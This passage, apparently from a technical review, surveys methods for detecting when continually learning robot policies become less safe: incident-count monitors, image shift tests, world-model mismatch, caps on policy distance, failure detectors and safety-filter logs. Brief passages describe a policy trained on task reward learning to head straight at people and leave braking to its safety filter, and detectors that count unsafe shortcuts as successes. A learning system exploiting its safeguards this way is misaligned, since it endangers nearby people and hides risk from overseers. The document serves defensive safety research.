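Wrongly marking clean episodes as incidents can delay detection much more than missing real incidents. If the record misses a fifth of incidents at random, the delay in detecting a rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000 grows from 8,900 episodes to about 11,100. If it also wrongly marks 1% of clean episodes as incidents, the recorded rate rises only from 10.8 to 12.4 per 1,000, and the delay grows to about 103,000 episodes. An automatic detector that labels episodes from camera images can make both kinds of mistake. When incidents are rare, it is worth having a person check every reported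 one, which takes much less work than checking every clean episode.

Labeling errors do the most harm when their rate changes as the robot changes. If incidents triple while the share that staff record falls from 90% to 30%, the recorded rate stays the same. Better reporting can set off an alarm even though the robot is as safe as before. Late reports only delay detection. Shin and colleagues note that e-detectors can use bets that remain valid when a limited fraction of the data is corrupted, but engineers would have to know a limit on that fraction.

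Every method has some trouble detecting very slow change. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that a detector can find any fixed increase in an average, but that detection necessarily takes longer the closer the new average is to the old one. Suppose the incident rate starts at 1 per 1,000 episodes and rises steadily by another 1 per 1,000 every 100,000 episodes. With increments set for a rate of 3 per 1,000, the score would not start to rise on average until about 82,000 episodes had passed. By then the fleet would have had about 34 more incidents than at the old rate.

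Engineers can make this worse by updating the old rate, p₀, from recent data. If they re-estimated it every 10,000 episodes, each new estimate would be only about 0.1 per 1,000 higher than the last, and the monitor might never raise an alarm. Keeping p₀ at the rate measured for the last fully tested version prevents this. Engineers may still have to explain an alarm that comes long after the rise began, when the robots, the updates and the surroundings may also have changed.

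## Detecting change in the surroundings and in the robot's behaviour

Counting incidents is a slow way to detect unsafe changes, because incidents are rare and someone has to label the episodes. Engineers can also monitor signals that need no labels: what the robot senses, how its body responds to commands, and what its policy would do in a fixed set of situations. These signals can change long before the first incident, but they can also change harmlessly, since unfamiliar surroundings or behaviour may still be safe.

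### Comparing new images with old ones

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of observations differ by more than chance would explain. Classical tests work well when each observation is a single number, such as the brightness of a room. A camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and engineers rarely know in advance which ones matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. They label the old observations 0 and the new ones 1, shuffle them, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, accuracy should stay near 50%. With 200 held-out images, accuracy above 56% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

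*VANE* (2026) measures how far a VLA's visual features in new tests lie from those in its training data. Images from the same episode are correlated, as rewards are, so *VANE* resamples whole episodes to estimate uncertainty.

The features should also come from a network that doesn't change. If they came from the robot's own vision network and it kept updating, the features could shift even though the room had not changed. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that two-sample tests detected shifts best when a pretrained classifier first reduced each image to fewer numbers. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) requires engineers to fix the rule for such a reduction before they see any data.

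### Predicting which image is more recent

Most two-sample tests assume a sample size chosen in advance, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023) explain in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*. Repeating one every day therefore produces false alarms, just as it does with incident counts. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, turned the classifier into a continuous monitor for robots:

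1. They set aside a random part of the robot's old images.
2. They train a network on pairs of the remaining images to pick the more recent one.
3. After each new episode, they pair one of its images with a random image from the set-aside part, and the network picks the one it rates as more recent.
4. They add the new image to the recent training images and update the network, which takes less than two seconds on a laptop.

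If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time, however good it is. The monitor's score after n episodes, of which the network got Sₙ right, is

Mₙ = exp(Sₙ) / [(1 + e)/2]ⁿ

The score starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These factors average 1, so this is a fair bet like those in an e-process. With an alarm level of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee requires new episodes to be *exchangeable* with old ones, meaning every ordering is equally likely.

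Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera. They trained it on daytime images and then showed it evening images in time order, starting at 5 pm. They compared it with two monitors that measure how far each new image lies from its nearest old one, and repeated the experiment 100 times:

| Monitor | Average episodes to alarm | Shifts missed | Average time of alarm |
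|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0% | 5:12 pm |
| Nearest image, using learned features | 37.44 | 1% | 5:30 pm |
| Nearest image, using raw images | 161.18 | 34% | 7:25 pm |

The aircraft consistently failed to follow the runway after about 6:20 pm, so recency prediction gave more than an hour's warning. The score takes 13 episodes to pass 100 even when every answer is right, so the monitor detected the shift almost as fast as it could. In 300 trials without a shift, it raised two false alarms.

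They also tested the monitor on a physical robot that floats on a granite table and imitates a docking spacecraft. After each episode, they stuck another white strip over the docking target. The monitor raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot failed to dock at episode 30. The other two monitors raised no alarm before the failure. This was a single run, but it shows the monitor's advantage over counting failures, since the robot was still docking successfully when the monitor raised the alarm.

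The monitor is worse at detecting subtle shifts. If the network is right less than 62% of the time, the score tends to fall even though something has changed. The score also lacks CUSUM's reset, so a long period without a shift delays detection. After 100 episodes without a shift, the network would typically need about 44 correct answers in a row to bring the score to 100, and after 1,000 episodes it would need about 330. This delay didn't appear in the experiments because the shifts began as soon as monitoring did.

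*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) reduces the delay by keeping part of the stake in reserve and starting new bets at every step. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period. On synthetic data and photographs, the monitor detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations. It also compares every observation with a fixed reference set, because a lasting shift would gradually come to look normal if new observations joined that set.

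An alarm from an image classifier doesn't show what changed. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose readable descriptions of the change and bet on them. This gave the fastest detection when the real change was simple to describe. They tested the method on text and image streams, including records from a clinical note-taking system, but not on robots.

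On a robot that keeps learning, the classifier may detect changes caused by the robot's own updates. If an update makes the arm approach from the other side, new images look different even when the shop hasn't changed. Using an image taken before the arm moves would reduce this problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that harmless changes in the surroundings also break the assumption behind the false-alarm guarantee. A camera-based monitor also misses changes the camera can't show, such as heavier stock or worn finger pads.

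### When the robot does not move as predicted

A *world model* is a network that predicts the robot's next sensor readings from its recent readings and its commands. Comparing these predictions with what happens can reveal a heavy load or a weak motor. For one measured quantity x, such as a joint's speed, the mismatch at time t is

e = (1/n) · Σ |x̂(t + i) − x(t + i)|, summed over i = 1 to n

where x̂ is the prediction and n is the number of steps predicted.

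In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) first used this mismatch only as an alarm. It rose clearly when they hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick. In a simulated arm holding a ball, it more than doubled, to about 1.0, when they altered the elbow's gearing to imitate a fault. But the mismatch had already reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up the ball. An alarm set low enough to detect the fault would therefore also have gone off during normal work, unless engineers set a separate threshold for each stage of the task.

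In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), the same researchers used the mismatch to start further learning. Their system predicts 15 steps ahead and tracks two mismatches, one averaged over all sensor readings and one for the reward. If either moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the world model and policy train on the new data while the robot keeps operating.

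They tested the system on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by cutting the speed of the three motors in one hind leg to a third. The robot began to trip and sometimes fell. Over nine runs, the robot needed an average of four minutes of further learning to walk steadily again. In another run, the measures never settled, and the system eventually ended the attempt.

The physical test used a one-tenth-scale model car that had learned to drive in simulation. On the real track it drove jerkily and crashed, and the mismatch surged. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes of learning. During roughly another 25 minutes of learning, it drove faster and took corners more tightly.

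Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car slipped and sometimes spun, and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average sensor mismatch barely rose because averaging over all the readings hid a clear error in the predicted turning speed. The car later learned to drive a little slower.

Their stopping rule judges whether learning has settled by checking for stable values of the reward, the two mismatches and three internal training signals. These signals track errors in the world model, errors in estimating future reward, and how much the policy is still improving. The rule has no separate safety test. Safety entered only through a penalty for hitting the track boundary, which was part of a reward that also increased with the car's speed. The paper gives no crash counts. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent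 has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and they recommend adding acceptance thresholds for each task, such as minimum safety bounds. The system responds to an unexplained mismatch by letting the robot experiment, although such a mismatch could also be a reason to slow or stop it.

The trigger can also miss slow change because the recent average it uses as a baseline rises with the mismatch. If the mismatch rises in a straight line, the newest value is only about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, however steep the rise, so the trend alone never reaches the threshold of three. Retraining the world model also shifts the baseline. In the ANYmal test, the retrained model's prediction error fell below the original level although the leg was still impaired. Newer designs such as *ε-WM* (2026) start adapting as soon as a prediction fails, which leaves even less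 time to notice the mismatch. Keeping a frozen copy of the world model for monitoring would preserve the original baseline.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) combined prediction error with a running estimate of the machine's physical properties, such as motor strength. The study used 240 runs of a real robotic crane driven by people, 160 of which included a collision or a slowed motor. Prediction error was better at detecting collisions and severe faults, while the estimates mainly detected milder slowdowns. Using only cameras, the system identified the impaired motor in 88% of cases. Knowing which motor is impaired could save engineers from rolling back an update when the problem is actually a worn motor. However, the method assumes fixed operating conditions, so a harmless change such as new terrain may cause false alarms.

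A more basic limitation of world models is that they can miss unsafe changes in the policy. They take the robot's commands as input, so if an update makes the robot swing its arm faster past people and the arm moves as commanded, the model's predictions may still match what happens.

### Comparing what two versions would do

Engineers can detect a change in the policy itself by giving the current and reference policies the same probe set and comparing their actions. No robot has to move if the probe set consists of recorded images, instructions and sensor readings. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) describes an early form of this idea, called network fingerprinting, which characterises a policy by its outputs in selected situations.

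A simple policy's actions in a few situations can reveal a lot about it. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (2022), a new policy for a simulated hopping robot learned only from a good policy's actions in five situations and scored 2,200, compared with the good policy's 2,450. A simulated walking robot needed more situations, and a VLA, which responds to images and written instructions, would probably need far more.

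Many policies choose an action by drawing from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Engineers can compare two such policies using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how strongly an action drawn from one policy tends to indicate that it did not come from the other. If both have the same standard deviation, the divergence in a given situation is

KL = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / (2s²)

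where m₀ is the reference policy's mean action and m₁ is the current policy's. If the standard deviations differ, the full formula has extra terms. For example, if an update doubles s but leaves the mean alone, the divergence from the reference policy is about 0.81 for each dimension of the action, while the short formula gives zero.

Many VLAs produce movements by gradually refining random noise. They can generate samples easily, but calculating the probability of a given movement is impractical. Engineers can instead draw many actions from each policy and compare the two sets. One measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is

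MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are actions from one policy, y and y′ are actions from the other, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two actions grows. *EVE* (2025) estimates MMD from samples in this way for robot policies. A chosen scale sets how quickly k falls with distance. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) sets this scale from expert demonstrations alone, so it stays the same for every policy compared.

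The *Wasserstein distance* is easier to interpret. It is the smallest average distance by which one set of actions would have to move to match the other. Suppose a policy chooses where to place the robot's hand, and an update shifts that position by 2 cm:

| Shift | Standard deviation | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm towards a person | 2 cm | 0.5 | 2 cm |
| 2 cm away from the person | 2 cm | 0.5 | 2 cm |
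| 2 cm towards a person | 0.5 cm | 8 | 2 cm |

None of these measures shows the direction of a change, so they can't distinguish an update that increases clearance from one that reduces it. KL divergence also depends on how variable the policy's actions were, so the same physical shift can give a value of 0.5 or 8.

Comparing whole sets of actions can reveal dangers that comparing their averages would miss. Suppose the reference policy passes a glass 10 cm to the left in half of its attempts and 10 cm to the right in the other half. An update that sends the hand straight at the glass has the same average, but the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of actions is 10 cm.

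Even two sets of samples from the same policy differ slightly, so engineers need to know how much distance to expect from chance alone. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) draws 200 actions from a demonstrator in each situation and splits them in half. The distance between the halves shows what a perfect copy would score. Engineers could do the same with the reference policy. They should check the largest distances as well as the average, because a KL divergence of 8 in one situation out of 1,000 adds only 0.008 to the mean.

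### Capping the distance

In its essay on systems that learn during deployment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes *drift bounds*. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The Initiative says none of the essay's proposals is fully developed. The learning rule in Wang and colleagues' robot fleet keeps the policy close to a frozen copy but sets no such limit.

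The distance has to be measured from the last fully tested version, just as CUSUM keeps the old rate as its reference. If each update moves the hand 2 mm in the same direction and s is 2 cm, each update has a KL divergence of 0.005 from the one before. After ten updates, which would take less than four hours at one every 23 minutes, the divergence from the tested version is 0.5, a hundred times as large.

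A cap on the KL divergence between the old and new policies can limit how much average performance changes. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives such a limit for language models, using the divergence in situations that the old policy visited. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose surroundings stay the same. If an episode scores between 0 and 1, the average score can change by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the total over an episode. A total of 0.02 therefore limits the change in success rate to 10 percentage points.

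Rare incidents need a much tighter cap, because an update could concentrate its whole effect on the few episodes in which someone is close. Even with a sharper version of the limit, the total would have to be at most about 0.0003 to guarantee that an incident rate of 1 per 1,000 episodes could not double. For an episode of 100 decisions with s at 2 cm, this allows a shift of about 0.05 mm per decision, which almost any useful update would exceed. Engineers can therefore use a practical cap to decide when to test again, but not to show that an update below the cap is safe.

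Some evidence suggests that distance is a useful signal for when to retest old skills. In small image-classification networks, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the network forgot. But large changes can be harmless. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a single training step changed the preferred action in about 10% of situations for an agent playing Atari games, and suggests that most such change may be unnecessary. A cap on distance that ignores this churn could trigger a full evaluation after almost every update. Engineers could base the cap on the distances of past updates that passed full testing.

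A fixed probe set also contains no new situations. If a shop installs a new type of shelf, two versions of a policy may agree on every old image but behave differently in front of the shelf. Engineers can look for such disagreements by feeding live sensor data to both the current policy and the reference policy while the robot carries out only the current policy's actions. A disagreement doesn't show which version is safer, because nobody has tested the reference policy in front of the new shelf either.

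## Early warning signals

A difference between two versions of a policy shows that the robot has changed, but not whether it has become more likely to hurt someone. A useful early warning signal changes before incidents become more frequent, with enough *lead time* (the gap between the alarm and the harm) for a person or a program to act. The signal must also raise few false alarms, because operators tend to ignore one that is usually wrong.

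### Shrinking margins

The most direct signals measure how much room for error the robot has left. A robot can log its smallest clearance each time it passes a person and its peak force each time it grips something. Every pass or grip adds a measurement, whereas almost none adds an entry to an incident log.

Suppose the smallest clearance follows a normal distribution and the robot touches the person when it reaches zero:

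| Version | Average clearance | Standard deviation | Clearance in the closest 5% of passes | Passes per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested version | 20 cm | 5 cm | below 11.8 cm | 32,000 |
| Update A | 17 cm | 5 cm | below 8.8 cm | 3,000 |
| Update B | 22 cm | 7 cm | below 10.5 cm | 1,200 |

Update A makes contact more than ten times as common. A CUSUM monitor set for this shift, with the threshold of 11.5 used for incidents, would detect it after about 64 passes. By then, the chance that the robot had already touched someone would be only about 2%. Detecting the shift by counting near misses (passes closer than 10 cm) would take about 250 passes, because a yes-or-no count discards the exact distances.

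Update B makes contact about 26 times as common, even though it increases the average clearance, because the clearance also varies more. A monitor of the average would show an improvement, so engineers should track the closest passes as well. The contact rates are rough, since they assume that the normal distribution holds far from the average, where there is almost no data to check it.

A robot that handles objects touches them all day, so its contact force can provide early warning, although only once contact begins. If its usual peak grip force rises from 20 to 30 newtons and the limit is 60, engineers can investigate before any grip exceeds the limit. A comparison with the reference policy would help show whether an update or worn finger pads caused the rise.

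### What safety filters and takeovers hide

A *safety filter* is a program between the policy and the motors. It checks each command against a fixed rule, such as that the arm must be able to stop before it reaches the nearest person, and replaces any command that breaks the rule. The incident count then reflects the policy and the filter together. Suppose the filter stops 99% of dangerous commands, and an update makes the policy issue five times as many:

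| Per 10,000 episodes | Dangerous commands | Filter interventions | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| After the update | 500 | 495 | 5 |

A CUSUM monitor would detect the rise in interventions after about 280 episodes. It would need about 28,000 episodes to detect the rise in incidents, and about 14 incidents would have happened by then. If the filter stopped every dangerous command, incidents would stay at zero however bad the policy became, until a camera lost sight of someone or the filter failed.

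Training can also make a policy depend on its safety filter. A reward based only on task success doesn't penalize a policy for heading straight towards people and leaving the filter to brake, and training may favour that route if it is faster. Engineers therefore need to log what the policy commanded as well as what the robot did.

Intervention counts can also be misleading. In Yang and Xu's simulation, a filter that tracked only the position of the gripper's tip could have missed the finger touching the table. A count can also fall because someone has relaxed the rule that triggers interventions. Engineers can keep the counts comparable by running the old rule in the background without letting it change commands.

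Human takeovers can hide harm in the same way, and how often they happen also depends on who is on shift. In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) replaced the operator's judgement with an alarm. Their policy refines each movement in steps, and the alarm measures how far these steps depart from the pattern learned from demonstrations. If the departure stays large, a person takes over, and the recording helps train the next version.

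A physical two-armed robot's success rate at stacking blocks rose from zero to 96.7% after 30 such takeovers, but reached only 58.3% when a skilled operator decided when to step in. This comparison shows which takeovers taught the robot more, but not which prevented more harm. The number of alarm-triggered takeovers also depends on the alarm's threshold, so a fall may mean only that the alarm has become less sensitive.

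### How failure detectors work

A *runtime failure detector* scores each moment of an attempt and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A false alarm here is an alarm during an attempt that would have succeeded. Four recent detectors use different inputs:

- *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the activity in a VLA's final layer, using both successful and failed attempts.
- Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduce FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful attempts alone. Its most consistent version uses camera features and the robot's state, and gives unfamiliar combinations a high score.
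- Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, introduce FIPER, which combines two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, and the other measures how scattered the policy's possible next movements are. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high over a short period.
- Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, use only camera images and the written instruction. Their monitor learns from episodes in which people have labeled the stages of the task and any failures.

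SAFE, FAIL-Detect and FIPER can set their thresholds by *conformal prediction*. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest score in each of several successful attempts and set the threshold at the largest. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions, it is no more likely than any earlier one to have the highest score. With 19 earlier attempts, the chance that the new one crosses the threshold and causes a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%. With ten, the number Römer and colleagues used for each physical task, it is at most 9%. In Yu and colleagues' 96-robot fleet, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a minute.

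SAFE scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one about 78% of the time on simulated tasks it had not trained on, compared with 50% by chance. Xu and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The best scores from each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots.

RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures on a physical robot and 11 of 12 in simulation, and it never triggered an unnecessary recovery. However, with only 40 physical trials, the true rate of unnecessary recoveries could still be as high as about 7% per trial (95% confidence). On a harder set of recordings, it detected failures much less reliably when trained on 52 labeled episodes rather than 100. Ajith and colleagues leave conformal calibration to future work.

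FIPER's results show how lead time trades off against false alarms. They are averages over three simulated and two physical tasks:

| FIPER's threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Varies over time, conformal | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Varies over time, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |

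The last version gives the earliest warning but flags more than a third of successful attempts. Even the conformal versions flagged more successes than the 1% to 10% they were set to allow. Their guarantee covers only familiar conditions, and the tests included altered objects and starting positions, which probably explains part of the excess.

All four detectors look for failure at the task, so they count an unsafe shortcut that works as a success.

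### Time as a hidden signal

A detector can seem to predict failure when it mostly measures time. Successful attempts usually end as soon as the robot finishes, while failed ones often run to a time limit. A clock that raises an alarm when an attempt lasts unusually long can therefore separate the two without any sensor. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, put such a clock through FIPER's own calibration and tests. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.50:

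| Task | FIPER, whole attempt | Clock, whole attempt | FIPER, attempts still running at a quarter of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Folding a rope (physical) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair (physical) | 0.97 | 1.00 | – |

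The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. At a quarter of the time limit, when the clock doesn't help predict failure, FIPER's accuracy was much closer to chance. But FIPER often raised its alarm sooner. On a measure that rewards early alarms, the clock was never significantly better, and it was clearly worse on the stacking and rope-folding tasks.

To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new simulated episodes. The clock scored 0.965 when attempts stopped at success, but 0.500 when the same attempts ran for a fixed time regardless of success. In a further 1,248 episodes, they added camera images to a detector that already used the robot's state and movements. This raised the detector's chance of scoring a failed attempt above a successful one by only 0.35 percentage points, less than the 2 points they had set in advance as a useful gain. They conclude that useful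 warning of the start of a failure has not yet been established.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the monitors ranked every failed attempt above every successful one on one simulated test suite, but on two physical tasks, one type of monitor ranked them correctly only 70% and 60% of the time. The small number of physical attempts does not explain the gap, since equally small samples of simulated attempts still gave 86% to 100%.

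The difference arose because the simulated recordings contained more of each failure. About 65% of the frames in a failed simulated attempt came after the failure began, compared with 9% to 14% on the physical robot, which an operator stopped about two seconds into the failure. The monitor therefore worked best when it had a long recording of a failure already under way, which does not help with early warning. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its own monitor, Sentinel, detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

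### Whether an alarm comes in time

A correct alarm is useful only if the failure can still be prevented. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this was possible in simulation by returning to saved moments of an attempt and trying different responses. Of 66 failures of one VLA, 14 had at least one moment from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, released any object it held and backed away, raised this number to 34.

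In those 34 failures, the last such moment came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor that measured time since the robot last made progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. By then it was usually too late to rescue the attempt, although stopping it could still save time.

They also calculated how many false alarms would cancel out that saving. Suppose a perfect detector stops every failing attempt immediately and the robot starts again. The highest false alarm rate worth accepting is

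f* = [p / (1 − p)] · F / (R + C)

where p is the share of attempts that fail, F is the cost of letting a failure run to the time limit, R is the net cost of an unnecessary reset, and C is the average cost of completing a task without a monitor. For the VLA with 66 failures, p was 0.137. With the cost of one reset as the unit, F was 0.227, R about 0.94 and C 0.297, so f* is about 2.9%. Across the two VLAs in the main tests, the limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%.

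This calculation counts only time and resets. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and stopping immediately prevented that damage, the same formula would allow about 14% false alarms. A detector that protects people could justify even more false alarms, as long as stopping was safe and operators didn't switch the detector off.

A detector's actual false alarm rate may differ from the rate it was set for. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a detector similar to SAFE and set it for a 5% false alarm rate, but on held-out tasks it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful attempts.

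### How an update invalidates a threshold

An update can have the same effect, because it changes the scores while the threshold stays where it was. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in successful attempts and 3 in failed ones. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. Now suppose an update shifts every score by the same amount:

| Shift in all scores | False alarms | Failures detected |
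|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% |
| +1 | 26% | 99% |
| −1 | 0.4% | 64% |

Operators would soon notice an upward shift in scores, but a downward shift is more dangerous because fewer alarms look like an improvement. In every row, a failed attempt still scores above a successful one 98% of the time, so a test of ranking alone would not reveal that the threshold is out of date.

A detector can become less accurate when conditions change. Xu and colleagues set alarm thresholds on a physical robot under familiar conditions, then gave it, for example, a crumpled towel to fold or a towel of a new colour to wipe with. Most versions of the detector performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful attempt. Thresholds set in the new conditions generally worked better. Some of the extra alarms may have been reasonable, though, because many successful attempts were slow or jerky.

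No one appears to have published a test of the same detector and threshold before and after a policy update. Zhang and colleagues come close, since they kept the same threshold while retraining their robot over several rounds. Their main results give the success rate after each round, but not the false alarm rate.

The Technical University of Munich's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model that stops when its uncertainty is high and then learns from a person's help. It stores each new skill in a separate add-on network, or adapter. This could keep old thresholds valid for old skills if the system always selects the right adapter. The announcement doesn't report false alarms or how early the robot stops.

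Engineers can reset the threshold after each update using successful attempts by the new version. But if those successes include more unsafe shortcuts than before, the detector will classify them as normal. Engineers should therefore also run the detector on recordings of earlier failures to check that it still flags them. If the detector uses the policy's internal activity, they need to run the new policy on the recorded images to do this.

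### Who decides which attempts succeeded

Resetting a threshold also requires labels, and fleets produce too many attempts for people to check them all. Vision-language models can judge recordings instead. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them physical. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. More recent models may do better.

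The judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. None scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. All five models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Cropping the image to the area that decided the outcome raised the best judge's score by about 2 points.

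When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, so failures can enter the calibration data as successes. If a robot succeeds in 70% of attempts and a judge is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures, about 11% of the attempts it labels successful will be failures. In the example above, setting the threshold so that 5% of the attempts labeled successful trigger an alarm would cut detection from 91% to about 43%. Checking even a few dozen calibration attempts by hand would therefore be worthwhile.

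### Signals inside the network

Some proposed signals measure the condition of the network itself. A *dormant unit* is one whose average activity on a set of inputs is close to zero compared with the rest of its layer. *Effective rank* measures how many independent patterns the layer's activity contains. One definition divides the singular values of the activity matrix, which give the strength of each pattern, by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and then calculates

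effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A third signal is the average size of the weights.

These measures concern loss of plasticity more than safety. In Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant, weights grew and units became unresponsive as its performance declined, but this doesn't establish what level should trigger an alarm or how early the warning would come. A low effective rank suggests that the network has fewer patterns to build on, although a policy that does one simple job may not need many. Zhu and colleagues' robots forgot old tasks while still learning new ones well, so a measure of plasticity might not have detected the problem.

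Each measure can also mislead. In a network whose units output either zero or an amount proportional to their input, multiplying all the weights and offsets feeding one layer by ten and dividing the weights leaving it by ten would change the average weight size but not the robot's behavior. A unit may also seem dormant because the situation it responds to is rare. If it responds only to a hand near the gripper, it will be inactive in recordings of an empty bench, and a method that resets unused units could erase it. The probe set therefore has to include people and other rare hazards.

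The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a more direct check in its essay on language models. If researchers could identify the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could test whether those features were still there after each batch of updates. This might require fewer resources than testing behaviour across many prompts, and it might reveal damage before behaviour changes. According to the essay, the tools for this do not yet exist because current methods describe fixed networks, not ones that are learning.

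Engineers might train a simple classifier to detect, from the internal activity of a robot's policy, whether a person is within reach, and then test it on the same set of images after each update. A fall in accuracy could mean that the policy has lost this information, or only that the information has moved to other units. If a new classifier trained on the updated policy is as accurate as the first one was before the update, the policy still contains the information. But the policy might no longer use it, so engineers would still have to test whether the robot slows down near people.

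SAFE's results suggest that a VLA's internal activity carries some information about whether the current attempt is failing. Predicting whether a future version of the model will be less safe is a different problem.

### Slow recovery from small disturbances

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach instability, an effect called *critical slowing down*. Let x be a robot's deviation from its intended path. In the simplest model, each step keeps a fraction f of the deviation and adds new random noise:

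x(t + 1) = f · x(t) + noise

Once the variance of x has settled, it must be the same before and after each step. If V is this variance and s² is the variance of the noise, then V = f²V + s², which gives

V = s² / (1 − f²)

As f approaches 1, the variance grows without limit:

| f | Variance of x, as a multiple of the noise variance | Correlation between successive values | Steps for a disturbance to halve |
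|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The deviation still averages zero in both rows, so monitoring the average would show no change. This early warning signal could help with drifting control parameters, where the average error can be very low until the loop becomes unstable. In the bursting example, each step multiplied a deviation by 1 − θ. As θ drifts from 1 towards 2, this factor approaches −1. The variance rises, as it does when the factor approaches +1, but successive values become negatively correlated, so an alarm triggered only by rising correlation would not detect the approaching instability.

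A quiet signal doesn't always mean a stable machine, because something may be hiding the oscillation, as slack in the X-15's control linkage could.

A noisier workplace can also raise the variance without bringing the robot any closer to instability. If f stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the variance rises to 5.33 times the original noise variance, almost the same as when f rises to 0.9 with the original noise. The correlation between successive values can distinguish these cases, but only if the noise is uncorrelated. A slow trend in the robot's average position also raises the correlation.

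Small changes in f take a lot of data to detect. A monitor needs roughly 600 successive readings to distinguish an f of 0.6 from 0.5 with 5% false alarms and 90% detection. The variance also becomes harder to estimate as f rises, which is when it matters most. At f = 0.9, a hundred readings give about as precise an estimate of the variance as ten independent ones. Many analyses also recalculate these measures over overlapping windows, which can create apparent trends by chance, as overlapping forecasts did for Han, Li and colleagues.

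The most serious objection for robots is that an update can change f in one jump. If f is 0.5 in one version and 1.1 in the next, there is no gradual rise to detect. A robot may also recover quickly from disturbances while taking an unsafe shortcut that passes too close to someone.

None of the robot studies above tests critical slowing down on a robot that keeps learning. In a simple test, engineers could move a robot's target by a few millimetres after each update, with nobody nearby, and time how long the arm takes to settle. This would measure recovery directly, without waiting for random disturbances. However, an arm that settles quickly in an empty workspace could still become unstable under a heavy load.

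## Telling harmless adaptation from degradation

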